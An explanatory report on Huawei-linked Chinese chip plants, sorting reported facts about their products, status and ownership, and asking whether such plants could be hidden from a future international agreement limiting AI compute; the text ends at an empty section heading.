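# Huawei-linked chip plants and whether they could hide AI chip production from an international agreement

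## Chip plants, AI accelerators and what an agreement would ask states to declare

Huawei is a Chinese technology company, based in Shenzhen, that makes telecommunications equipment and phones and designs chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon. Since 2022, journalists, industry analysts and US officials have reported that Huawei backs a group of Chinese chip plants and toolmakers that do not carry its name. Some of these plants may be able to make the processors that run AI models. This raises the question of whether a country could join an international agreement limiting AI computing power and still make AI chips in factories that the other parties do not know about, or know only under a false description.

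### From wafer to accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip built for training or running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is a well-known example, and Huawei sells a competing series called Ascend. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides production into design, fabrication and packaging. Manufacturers then build the packaged chips into servers and mount the servers in data-centre racks.

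A chip plant, or fab, makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Advanced processors are normally made on wafers 12 inches across, according to the research group Epoch AI. The fab's machines deposit a film of material on the wafer, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted parts, inspect the result and start again with the next layer. MacroPolo's *Inside an AI Chip*, an older primer, puts the total at more than 300 steps. The finished wafer carries a grid of rectangular chips, called dies, which a saw then cuts apart. The share of dies that work is the yield, and it matters as much as the number of wafers. If a wafer holds 60 large dies, a yield of 50 percent leaves 30 usable ones and a yield of 20 percent leaves 12.

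To become an accelerator, a working die must be packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC packages today's leading AI chips by placing the processor die and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin slice of silicon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. An H100 has one processor with six stacks around it, five of which are active in most versions.

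Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that fabs make the processor dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipment, with the memory already in hand. Those figures are for the big American designs, and a Chinese plant could well be slower. The steps come in the same order, though, which limits what a secret fab could do alone. It would produce only dies, and someone would still have to find memory for them and package them, either in secret or by diverting supplies from a known site. Packaging can be the tighter limit even in the open market, and Epoch AI identifies it as the main bottleneck for leading AI chips from late 2024 to early 2025.

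### Process generations and the light that prints them

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology, or process, by a number of nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. Mature processes, usually 28 nm and above, make chips for cars, appliances and sensors, and governments control them less tightly. China's main AI accelerators are made on 7 nm-class processes. The nanometre number no longer corresponds to any one measured length on the chip, so people can disagree about which generation a process belongs to. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) discusses a teardown of a recent Huawei phone processor and places the newest process of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, in the 7 nm class. That process packs transistors more densely than its predecessors did but remains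 well behind foreign rivals in efficiency. An agreement that set limits by generation would first have to define how inspectors should determine a process's generation.

Lithography, the printing step, mostly determines a chip's generation. Older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm. The newest use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nm, which prints much finer lines in a single exposure. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and China has no access to them, according to *Semiconductors*, an industry overview by the Berlin institute MERICS. The block dates to an informal understanding that the first Trump administration reportedly reached with the Dutch government in early 2020. ASML was about to ship at the time, according to industry sources quoted in *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the Center for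 Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

A fab without EUV can still make 7 nm chips. It splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn with DUV light, fitting each set of lines into the gaps left by the one before. This is called multiple patterning. TSMC reached mass production at 7 nm by 2018 without EUV. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022, and perhaps a year earlier, starting with simple ones for mining cryptocurrency. In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, a phone with a far more complex 7 nm processor made by SMIC.

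Every extra exposure the method requires takes time and adds a chance of misalignment. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, reports that Chinese makers have now stretched DUV to nearly the 5 nm class, but with larger dies, lower yields and longer manufacturing times. Experts told Stokel-Walker that going further is unlikely to pay. That is a good reason to doubt that a private company would do it, but a weaker reason to doubt that a government would, if it wants the chips and does not need to profit from them.

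DUV machines are also hard to replace, which makes secrecy harder because a fab that depends on foreign tools has foreign suppliers who know where the tools went. In late 2023 industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could not supply even 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm plant requires. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Shanghai company delivered the first five machines of a Chinese programme for immersion DUV lithography (the more advanced kind of DUV, which prints through a film of water), and that fabs were testing them. The programme is aimed at 28 nm, and MERICS cautions that years can separate the testing of a tool from volume production. Lithography is also only one of the tool types a fab needs. For now, a Chinese 7 nm plant probably still leaves evidence with foreign suppliers,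 but that may not always be true.

### How Huawei lost its suppliers

In late 2018, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm processors. Both designed the chips themselves and paid TSMC to make them. Huawei began to lose access to TSMC in May 2019, when the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List. Companies need a licence to export US goods to foreign parties on this list. The department's stated grounds included alleged violations of US sanctions on Iran and obstruction of justice.

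The listing stopped less than Washington intended because it covered only goods subject to US export rules. Chips that TSMC made in Taiwan to Huawei's designs generally fell outside those rules, even though TSMC made them on American equipment. A year later the US Department of Commerce complained about this in a press release, *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* (2020), and announced a rule to end it. Foreign plants using certain American chipmaking tools would need a licence to supply Huawei with chips of Huawei's own design. Chips already in production were exempt if they shipped within 120 days. A briefing by the law firm Orrick, *Commerce Department Expands Export Controls Regarding Huawei* (2020), gives the cut-off as 14 September 2020.

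Huawei could still buy foreign-made chips that other companies had designed, and it stockpiled them on a huge scale. A second rule that August, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), extended the restriction to those chips. The restrictions hurt Huawei badly. According to CSIS, its revenue fell 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021, and in early 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with 240 million in 2019.

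That left SMIC, which has since made both phone processors and a line of AI chips for Huawei, according to MERICS. SMIC is itself under US restrictions and has other customers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited 7 nm-class output as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than the ability to design them. Huawei therefore has an ordinary commercial reason to want more fabs, and to keep its name off them while a US blacklist restricts companies by name. The history so far can be explained without assuming a plan to hide production from a future treaty.

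### What a compute agreement would cover

A compute agreement here means an international agreement that limits the computing power used for AI or the chips that supply it. None was in force in December 2026, and the talks under way were about other things. China and the United States agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026). Britain wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, but none of the four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) limits computing power. In September, President Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow AI development. The executive behind the proposal concedes that a verifiable limit between China and the United States may not be achievable, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*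 (Hsiao, 2026).

Thus, only proposals describe what such an agreement would require. One of the fuller ones, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), assumes strong political will on all sides and examines how the United States and China could check on each other. It starts from the premise that each side has to know where the other's AI chips are. One way to find out would be to count the chips in data centres. States would report their data centres and the chips in them, inspectors would visit and check a random sample, and cameras would watch for chips leaving.

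The trouble is that inspectors can count only in the data centres they know of. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be too easy to build a secret data centre or to hide AI chips among ordinary computers. They allow that a search might find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. But developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many locations, so that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together, and sites of that size are much harder to spot. Their answer is to follow the chips from the factory. The bookkeeping is simple:

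chips in existence = chips at the start + chips made since − chips scrapped

If the "made since" figure is too low, even a perfect inspection of every declared data centre will not reveal the error, because the missing chips were never recorded. The parties might therefore have to declare fabs as well as data centres. A declaration here means a state's formal report of its relevant sites, equipment and output to a verification body. Scher and Thiergart propose that states register their key production facilities, admit inspectors to the fabs and accept continuous monitoring there. They also propose export controls on chipmaking tools to limit the number of countries involved.

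Scher and Thiergart consider new chips comparatively easy to track, since fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones. They also think that monitoring critical parts of the supply chain, such as EUV machines, would likely make it feasible to prevent covert production for years. This second point is doubtful for China, because SMIC makes its 7 nm chips in plants that have no EUV machines, and a verifier who tracked those machines would miss the plants. Tracking DUV machines instead is possible in principle, but there are many more of them and they also print chips for cars and appliances. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their scheme depends on whether alternative ways of making chips become viable, but one was already viable for 7 nm-class chips when they wrote.

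### Undeclared plants and relabelled plants

A state could hide some of its chip production in two ways. It could omit a fab from its declaration (an undeclared plant), or it could give a false owner, product or process generation for a fab that is known or even declared (a relabelled plant).

To catch an undeclared plant, someone has to notice a large building, its power supply, its deliveries of tools or the engineers it hires. A relabelled plant's location is already known, but someone has to find out which chips it makes, and its equipment may not reveal that. CSIS reports that nearly all the tools used for chips at 10 nm and below can also make chips at 14 nm and above, and vice versa, with reuse rates sometimes above 90 percent. A list of a plant's machines may therefore be little help in determining which of these chips it makes. The figure applies to generations close to each other,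 and a plant equipped only for much older chips would presumably need a good deal of new machinery before it could make advanced ones. An undeclared plant can also become a relabelled one if outsiders find it and the state then declares it as something harmless.

Press and government sources have reported concealment from US export controls, but concealment from a compute agreement is hypothetical because no such agreement exists. The methods for the two would only partly overlap. To evade the Entity List, a company has to keep foreign sellers and US licensing officers from connecting a purchase with a listed buyer. A false owner may be enough for that, even if everyone in the city knows what the plant is. Under a treaty that counted every advanced fab in the country, the owner's name would hardly matter, and the deception would have to be about the plant's existence, its process or its output.

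A compute agreement would also change who is responsible for a hidden fab. China never consented to the American controls, so a Chinese firm that gets around them does not break any promise made by Beijing. Under an agreement, the Chinese government would sign the declaration, so a missing or mislabelled fab would mean the state was either lying or unaware of what its own companies were doing. Reports about Huawei's suppliers cannot settle whether Beijing would take that risk, but they are better evidence of how large these plants are, what they can make, and how long they went undetected when the people looking for them had no right to go inside.

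## The plants reported to be part of Huawei's network

Almost everything published about these plants comes from journalists quoting unnamed sources. There are also some company announcements and a few official findings, chiefly the entries on the US blacklist. Analysts and trade groups have added lists and estimates, but they often built them from the same press reports, so a claim that appears in ten places may have a single source. Reports from 2022 and 2023 mostly concerned memory, sensors and power chips, and claims about plants for AI chips became prominent only in 2025.

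### The first reports, 2022 and 2023

At least one of the plants was never secret. Shenzhen SwaySure Technology registered in March 2022 and soon announced that Yukio Sakamoto would be its chief strategy officer. Sakamoto had been in charge of the Japanese memory maker Elpida when it went bankrupt in 2012. SwaySure was to make DRAM, the working memory of phones, computers and servers. In *Tech war*, a South China Morning Post article, Deng and Pan used a company registry to identify SwaySure's owner, a Shenzhen city fund. They took the name of SwaySure's chief executive, Liu Xiaoqiang, a former manager of several TSMC plants, from a Taiwanese newspaper. All this was public in 2022, and the later reports added the connection to Huawei.

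In October 2022 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, described Pengxinwei (PXW) as a little-known Shenzhen start-up that might help Huawei get round US sanctions. A former Huawei executive runs the company, according to eeNews Europe.

In August 2023, Bloomberg reported on a presentation that the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main American trade group for chipmakers, had shown at one of its meetings. According to the SIA, Huawei had acquired two existing plants and was helping to build at least three more, with an estimated $30 billion in state support. The plants carried other companies' names, which might let them buy American equipment that Huawei itself could not.

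Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* lists what each plant was supposed to make. The two acquired plants belonged to Fujian Jinhua, which made standard memory chips, and Si'En in Qingdao, which made microcontrollers (the small processors in appliances and cars) and chips that switch electric power. Pengxinwei was to specialise in image sensors and radio chips. Shenzhen Pensun Technology (PST) was to make logic chips, which process data, at 28 and 40 nm. SwaySure would supply Huawei with memory for cars, consumer electronics and wearables.

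Tom's Hardware mentions at least three plants beyond those five, for a total of eight or more. Fox Business' *Huawei building secret chip network to dodge US sanctions* reports two established plants and three under construction. The total of five is probably right, since Pengxinwei, Pensun and SwaySure are the obvious candidates for the three under construction.

None of the five plants was supposed to make AI chips. Tom's Hardware judged that Huawei would not be able to produce advanced processors at any of them, and that Chinese companies would likely need decades to reach the leading edge with Chinese tools. This was one writer's inference from the plants' stated products. In the same month, Huawei launched its phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC. The launch showed that Huawei had better access to advanced chips than the list of plants suggested, though it did not refute the point about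 Chinese tools, because SMIC had foreign equipment.

The SIA had conflicting interests. Its members compete with Chinese chipmakers and had reason to draw attention to state money going to their rivals. But they also sell to China, and a month earlier the SIA had publicly urged Washington to hold off on further export restrictions. A greater weakness is that the SIA's information came from the press. According to Fox Business, the SIA told Bloomberg that several news outlets had reported these developments months before it mentioned them at a meeting on market trends. Its presentation therefore cannot confirm those earlier reports, some of which may well have been Bloomberg's own.

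A spokesperson for the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Fox Business it was no surprise that Huawei, Fujian Jinhua, PXW and others had sought substantial state support, given the restrictions on them. The spokesperson did not say that Huawei owned or ran the other companies.

In October 2023 Bloomberg reported that Taiwanese companies were helping to build plants in the group. A firm that installs cleanrooms or chemical supply lines knows that a building will be a fab and roughly how big it will be, but it may not know who will run the fab once the machines arrive or which chips it will make.

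### Three sites at Guanlan

The most specific claim about AI chips comes from a May 2025 Financial Times report on three neighbouring sites in Guanlan, a suburb of Shenzhen near Huawei's headquarters. The newspaper relied on unnamed people close to the manufacturers, visits to the area and satellite images, which show construction from 2022 onwards. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025), the newspaper described one site as Huawei's own plant for 7 nm phone processors and Ascend AI chips. It would be Huawei's first attempt to make its own high-end chips. SwaySure ran the second site, and the third belonged to SiCarrier, a maker of chipmaking tools that began in a Huawei laboratory.

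Accounts of the same report disagree about whether Huawei's plant was running. heise online reports in *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* that Huawei put the plant into operation and made 7 nm chips there from the start. According to TrendForce, construction was nearly finished and full operation was at least a year away, because Huawei planned to rely heavily on Chinese equipment that nobody had yet tested in production. Both could be right if a few machines were already processing trial wafers. The later date is easier to believe, though, because TrendForce gives a reason for it, and because making 7 nm chips with DUV light is hard even on proven machines. heise online itself doubts that a newcomer could simply acquire such a process and suggests SMIC may have helped.

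Sources also disagree about whose plant it is. The South Korean trade publication The Elec looked into the same group of companies that month, and its sources thought the building the Financial Times had attributed to Huawei was more likely SwaySure's. The Elec also concluded from satellite images that SwaySure had three fabs. Tsai and Li report both points in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, an English summary for the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES. The three fabs may be the same Guanlan buildings attributed to a different company, but Tsai and Li do not give the fabs' location.

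If the plant is SwaySure's, it would presumably make memory, so the best-known candidate for a Huawei processor plant would not make processors. Both attributions come from unnamed sources, and satellite images cannot show which is correct, because memory and logic plants look much alike from above. The Financial Times gave more detail about the plant's purpose, and its account is perhaps somewhat more likely to be correct.

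The newspaper's list of the other plants' products, which cites information from BIS, is less disputed. In TrendForce's summary, Fujian Jinhua and SwaySure made memory, Si'En and Pengjin made power chips, and Pengxinwei and Pensun made older kinds of logic chips. This list is closer to an official account than the other lists, and it does not show any of these six companies making 7 nm chips.

The toolmaker SiCarrier is next door. Chipmakers and toolmakers commonly work together on production lines, but heise online considers the closeness here unusual. A fab beside its toolmaker can try out new machines without involving an outside customer. In March 2025, after years of keeping a low profile, SiCarrier showed about 30 tools at a trade fair in Shanghai, including machines for etching, deposition and testing. It had attracted attention in 2023 with a patent on making 5 nm chips with DUV light.

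Tsai and Li report that one of SwaySure's fabs uses only SiCarrier's tools. That is hard to believe of a volume production line in 2025. TrendForce's description of the Shanghai exhibits mentions no lithography machine, which every fab needs. In late 2023, the experts CSIS consulted thought Chinese toolmakers were still far from able to equip a 7 nm plant. A trial line, or a line with mostly Chinese tools, would fit the evidence better.

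### Where the figure of eleven fabs comes from

The most widely repeated claim about the network's size is that Huawei controls at least eleven fabs, at least five of which can make 7 nm-class chips. It dates from May 2025 and comes from The Elec and Quasarzone, a Korean computer-hardware site, which cited unnamed industry sources. Tsai and Li summarised it for DIGITIMES, an analyst who posts as Jukanlosreve spread it on X, and the technology site Wccftech repeated it, crediting The Elec. In July 2026, the trade site Block & Files wrote that Huawei might control at least eleven fabs, and TechRadar repeated this in *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026). None of these articles adds a source who had counted the plants independently.

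Tsai and Li say the eleven fabs belong to seven companies that Huawei controls "directly or indirectly". Four are in Shenzhen (Pengxinwei, Pensun, SwaySure and Pengjin), and the others are Si'En in Qingdao, Fujian Jinhua, and DGGMT in Dongguan. The total of eleven is hard to reproduce from the details. Tsai and Li list nine production fabs, five belonging to Si'En and two each to Pengxinwei and Pensun. Eight of the nine handle 12-inch wafers and one handles the older 8-inch size. Adding the three fabs that The Elec attributes to SwaySure brings the total to twelve, and that leaves out Pengjin, DGGMT and Fujian Jinhua, which also has active production lines. The Elec may have counted only some of these, or treated several buildings as one fab. Without a list of sites, eleven is best read as about a dozen.

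The claim about five advanced plants is weaker. Tsai and Li call them capable of "sub-7nm" processes, while Wccftech says they can make 7 nm chips. Strictly, "sub-7nm" means a generation beyond 7 nm, which SMIC itself was barely reaching in 2025. A mistranslation could explain the difference, since a common Korean expression for "7 nm or below", which includes 7 nm itself, is easily translated as "sub-7nm".

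Two of the five named plants, SwaySure and Si'En, seem unlikely to make chips even at 7 nm. SwaySure makes memory, and the world's leading memory companies were still on what the industry calls 10 nm-class processes in 2025. A Chinese newcomer ahead of Samsung would have been major news, and reports a year later had SwaySure starting at 28 nm. Tsai and Li say Si'En specialises in chips for connected devices, and the SIA's list put its processes between 28 and 180 nm. That leaves Pengxinwei, Pensun and DGGMT as plausible candidates. Tsai and Li quote an insider on who is thought to run the plants, but they quote no insider on what the plants can make. They also name no chip from any of the five that someone has taken apart and measured.

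DIGITIMES itself took a narrower view in a series of articles that summer. The introduction to *Huawei's shadow fabs* (2025) names three plants, all in Shenzhen: Pengxinwei (which it calls "Pengxin Micro"), SwaySure and Pensun. One instalment, presumably the one about Pensun, covers mature processes, which casts some doubt on the idea that all three had reached 7 nm.

The Korean reports also describe ten research sites in Shenzhen, Dongguan and Qingdao, which Huawei operates through eight affiliates. The third phase of one Dongguan complex would cost about $4.3 billion, and another cluster there has six large buildings. According to Tsai and Li, many analysts infer from the sites' size that they do some manufacturing as well as research. Size is weak evidence, since a serious chip research centre also needs large cleanrooms and expensive tools. But those tools could make modest numbers of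 chips, and an estimate that counts only production fabs would miss those chips.

### The AI chip plants due in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that one plant dedicated to Huawei's AI processors was due to start production by the end of the year and two more in 2026. Its unnamed sources said the plants were meant for Huawei, but it was unclear who owned them. Huawei denied planning fabs of its own. The Guanlan plant might be one of the three, because it was expected to start at roughly the same time. Adding the three plants to the Guanlan site, or to the eleven fabs, therefore risks counting some buildings twice.

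It is hard to establish whether these plants have begun production, and the evidence from 2026 is mostly indirect. TechRadar's July 2026 article *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* says in passing, without citing a source, that Huawei still relies on SMIC to make its processors. *AI半導体量産に走る「ファーウェイ」*, in the October 2026 issue of the Japanese business magazine FACTA, describes Huawei as having begun to move towards opening manufacturing sites. That is vague, but it would be an odd way to describe a company that already had several advanced fabs at full output.

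The new plants had probably not added much to Huawei's supply by the autumn of 2026, even if one or more of them had started production. At its annual conference that September, Huawei brought forward the dates for new Ascend chips but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). The shortage does not prove that the new plants are idle, because demand for AI chips in China is very large, a plant in its first year may scrap most of what it makes, and memory could be the bottleneck. Still, three new fabs working well would have relieved some of the pressure on SMIC, whose 7 nm-class output remained scarce in 2026.

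### A memory plant with SwaySure

In July 2026 many outlets reported that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government were setting up a 12-inch DRAM plant in Shenzhen that would make 140,000 wafers a month and start at 28 nm. The story began with a post on X by the account SemiconductorsX. The technology site Wccftech picked it up on 11 July in *Huawei Aims To Reduce The DRAM Supply Shortage* (Sohail, 2026), which labelled it a rumour and rated it 55 percent, or "plausible", with one point out of five for corroboration. DIGITIMES followed two days later with *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026). The news site tbreak pointed out that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese authorities had confirmed none of it.

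Some of the supposed news was four years old. The post mentions a former TSMC director as chief executive and a former Elpida executive as strategist. These are almost certainly Liu and Sakamoto, whom Deng and Pan had written about in 2022. Sakamoto had died by May 2025, when Tsai and Li referred to him as "the late". The output figure is not new either, according to Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?*, which reproduces much of an article from the site XDA Developers. The article also says public records indicate that SwaySure already has a production line running. TechRadar dated the first link between Huawei and SwaySure to the Financial Times report of 2025, but SwaySure was already on the SIA's list in 2023.

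Apart from the recycled details, there is little new information. SwaySure exists, probably makes some memory already, and may intend to make much more. A capacity of 140,000 wafers a month would be a little over half of the 265,000 that analysts attribute to CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. SwaySure was founded in 2022, so this figure is an ambition rather than its current output.

SwaySure matters for AI chips mainly if it can make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Analysts on X think it is meant to, but they infer this from motive, because Huawei needs HBM for its Ascend chips and US export controls have largely cut China off from South Korean supplies. In *Huawei eying possible DRAM market entry* (Patrizio, 2026), Jim Handy, a memory analyst at Objective Analysis, gives a technical reason for doubt. Handy thinks SwaySure should manage 8-gigabit chips with reasonable yields at 28 nm, but probably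 not HBM, which currently uses chips with two or three times that capacity. Handy guesses that products will arrive by 2028 and that Huawei and SwaySure might take 2 to 5 percent of the DRAM market by 2030 if the present shortage lasts. Handy had heard the 28 nm figure, possibly from the same post, so this is not separate confirmation.

A Reuters report of 24 July 2026, based on more than a dozen interviews, provides better evidence about Huawei's memory supply. For months CXMT had been raising its prices to Huawei and refusing requests for relief. In June it abruptly ordered a group of SiCarrier engineers out of the cleanrooms at its main research site in Hefei, where they had been helping to maintain equipment. SiCarrier's executives attributed this to the dispute with Huawei, according to two people familiar with the matter. The companies still do business with each other.

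The episode suggests that SwaySure could not yet meet Huawei's needs in mid-2026, since Huawei would have had less reason to haggle with CXMT if it had a good supply of its own. CXMT has also produced its own HBM, though Reuters's sources put it two generations behind the foreign leaders. An AI chip plant at Guanlan would probably have to get its memory from CXMT, from stockpiles or from abroad. The episode also shows that SiCarrier's staff have worked inside a major fab that nobody counts as part of Huawei's network, so the presence of SiCarrier engineers or equipment in a plant does not mean the plant is part of that network.

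### Names, products and status

The five companies' names are easy to confuse, and a reader could count the same company more than once. Pensun was formerly called Pengxinxu, or PXX. Tsai and Li spell the former name "Pengxinshu", and TrendForce abbreviates the company's name as "PSR" where others write PST. Pengxinwei is a different company from Pengxinxu, though their names differ by only one syllable. SwaySure's Chinese name is Shengweixu.

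In the table, "stated product" is what the plant makes according to the company, the SIA's list or BIS information, and "suspected product" is what others think it makes or could make.

| Name and aliases | Place | Stated product | Suspected product | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pengxinwei (PXW, Pengxin Micro) | Shenzhen | Image sensors, radio chips, older logic chips | 7 nm-class logic, according to unnamed sources | Unnamed sources reported two production fabs in May 2025 |
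| Pensun (PST; formerly Pengxinxu, PXX) | Shenzhen | Logic chips at 28 and 40 nm | 7 nm-class phone chips, according to unnamed sources | Unnamed sources reported two production fabs in May 2025 |
| SwaySure (SWX, Shengweixu) | Guanlan, Shenzhen | DRAM for cars and consumer devices | HBM for Ascend chips, by analysts' inference | Public records indicated a working line by July 2026; the 140,000-wafer plan is unconfirmed |
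| Si'En (SiEn) | Qingdao | Microcontrollers at 28 to 180 nm, power chips | 7 nm-class chips, according to unnamed sources, which is implausible | Unnamed sources reported five production fabs in May 2025 |
| Fujian Jinhua (JHICC) | Fujian province | Standard DRAM | None beyond memory | Active production lines in May 2025, according to Tsai and Li |
| Huawei's own Guanlan site | Guanlan, Shenzhen | None known | 7 nm phone processors and Ascend AI chips, according to unnamed sources; memory, if the plant is really SwaySure's | Nearly complete or already operating in May 2025, depending on the account |
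| Pengjin (PJHT) | Shenzhen | Power chips | None | On the Korean list of seven companies in May 2025; stage of production unclear |
| DGGMT | Dongguan | Phone chips, according to Tsai and Li | 7 nm-class chips, according to unnamed sources | On the Korean list in May 2025; stage of production unclear |
| SiCarrier | Guanlan, Shenzhen | Chipmaking tools | Tools for making 5 nm chips with DUV light, inferred from a patent | Showed about 30 tools in March 2025; had engineers working at CXMT until June 2026 |

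On present evidence, most of the network has little to do with AI processors. Power chips, sensors and standard memory are useful to a company that makes phones, car electronics and telecommunications equipment, and most conceivable limits on computing power would not cover them. The plants worth a verifier's attention are the Guanlan site, Pengxinwei, Pensun and DGGMT for processor dies, and SwaySure if it ever learns to make HBM. The case for AI chip production at each of these five rests at best on unnamed sources or analysts' inference. There is much better public evidence that the companies exist and have built, or are building, plants.

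## Who owns the plants and what ties them to Huawei

When a news report calls a factory "Huawei's plant", Huawei may own shares in it, pay for it, supply its managers and engineers, supply its tools and manufacturing process, or buy what it makes. A company can do one of these without the others. SMIC, for example, makes Huawei's phone processors but does not belong to Huawei. An inspector would mostly want to know who decides what a plant makes, which a share register may not show.

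### Huawei's shareholdings

Huawei openly owns shares in many chip companies through Hubble, its wholly owned investment firm. It set up Hubble in April 2019, a month before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, according to *Huawei's ‘Spare Tyre 2.0’ and the Limits of US Sanctions*, a 2025 commentary by Masashi Umehara for RUSI, a London defence think tank. Hubble has since invested in more than 60 Chinese chip companies. Tsai and Li cite a South Korean count of at least 79 by mid-2023.

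Where the sizes of Huawei's stakes in its suppliers are published, they are small. Small stakes give Huawei a relationship with a supplier but not control of it. Huawei holds 2 percent of HHCK, which makes packaging materials, and 4 percent of Vertilite, which makes chips for optical communications, according to Nikkei Asia's *Huawei’s web of chipmaking firms scales up independent supply chains*. It also has small stakes in a maker of photoresist (the light-sensitive coating used in lithography) and a supplier of valves and gas pipes.

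None of those companies is one of the suspected plants. Tsai and Li write, citing Bloomberg, that Huawei and a Shenzhen city investor had both put money into Pengxinwei, Pensun and SwaySure. But they also describe the Shenzhen plants as wholly owned by the city investor, which would rule out a Huawei stake. Bloomberg's *China Secretly Transforms Huawei Into Most Powerful Chip War Weapon* (2023), an investigation based partly on company registers, attributes the holdings to the city investor alone. There is no good public evidence that Huawei is a registered shareholder in any of the suspected plants.

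### The city's money

The city investor is Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group (SZMII). Bloomberg searched Tianyancha, a Chinese database of company registrations, and found that SZMII had invested in about a dozen companies in the chip supply chain, including three Huawei-linked fabs. The US House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) wrote to the Commerce Secretary that SZMII was believed to ultimately control Pengxinwei, SwaySure and Pensun. The committee's sources for SwaySure and Pensun include posts on Baidu, a Chinese web portal, and a programmers' blog. Its conclusion about ownership is still probably right, because the searches of company registrations support it. Outside Shenzhen, Tsai and Li place Si'En under the Qingdao city commission that manages state assets, and DGGMT under its counterpart in Dongguan.

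The claim that the city's money serves Huawei comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who said SZMII had direct orders to support China's chip industry and Huawei in particular. TrendForce (2023) cites the timing as support, because Shenzhen created SZMII in May 2019, the month Huawei was blacklisted. SZMII attributes its founding to the city's development plans and a reform of state companies. A city could hardly plan and fund an investment company in two weeks, so either the timing is a coincidence or Shenzhen, like Huawei, expected the blacklisting.

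SZMII also looks too small to be the only source of state support for Huawei's plants. The American chip industry estimated that support at $30 billion, while SZMII's total assets at the end of 2022 were about $5.6 billion, including its investments in unrelated companies. If the estimate is right, most of the money must have come later or from somewhere else.

### Tracing Pengxinwei

Pengxinwei is the easiest of the plants to trace, because its owner described it in print. SZMII set the company up in June 2021 through a subsidiary called Shenchao Technology, according to Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group's *2021 年度报告*, its annual report for that year. Every shareholding in the chain is 100 percent:

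Pengxinwei → Shenchao Technology → SZMII → Shenzhen's state-assets commission

The stated purpose was to make chips under contract for cars, connected devices and phones. SZMII wanted capacity of more than 20,000 wafers by 2025, presumably per month. Huawei does not appear in the chain. However, SZMII also charted a different project, a supply chain for power chips made of silicon carbide and similar materials. That chart lists Huawei's design subsidiary, HiSilicon, under chip design and SiCarrier under equipment. The city was therefore planning around Huawei in 2021 and was willing to say so publicly, though for chips that have little to do with running AI models.

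The United States blacklisted Pengxinwei in December 2022. The *2022 年度报告* (2023) of Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group (SZMII), published the following June, no longer mentions Pengxinwei, SiCarrier, SwaySure or Pensun, although SZMII's assets had quadrupled to 38.9 billion yuan. Sanctions are the obvious explanation, but SZMII still named its project with SMIC, which had been on the same blacklist since 2020. It may have seen no point in keeping quiet about SMIC, a large and well-known company.

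SZMII's accounts are harder to explain. A fab costs billions of dollars, and a parent company's consolidated accounts normally include the buildings and machines of the subsidiaries it controls. But at the end of 2022, SZMII reported fixed assets of only 257 million yuan (about $37 million) and no construction in progress. It had put 23.1 billion yuan into a class of equity investments normally used for stakes too small to give control, and it owed 23.7 billion yuan under "other payables". The published accounts do not list the companies it invested in or the creditors it owed this money to.

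SZMII owned Pengxinwei on the register but may not have regarded itself as controlling it, which would fit the claim that somebody else runs the plant. However, SZMII seems to have treated another chipmaker similarly. In 2021 it bought the whole of Founder Microelectronics, an existing Shenzhen manufacturer, yet it reported group revenue of just 15 million yuan that year, too little to include a working fab. The accounts may therefore reflect how SZMII handles its companies in general. In 2022 it also looked into cases of holding a controlling stake without exercising control, a common complaint about Chinese state firms, but it did not name the companies.

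Public information identifies the plant's owner, the city of Shenzhen, but not who gives its managers their instructions. The ownership alone matters for a compute agreement, because Shenzhen could hardly claim not to know about a fab whose only shareholder is the city's own investment company. Officials in Beijing might know less about it.

SZMII had 62 employees at the end of 2022, enough to manage investments but far too few to run a fab, so the plants' expertise had to come from elsewhere.

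### Managers and engineers

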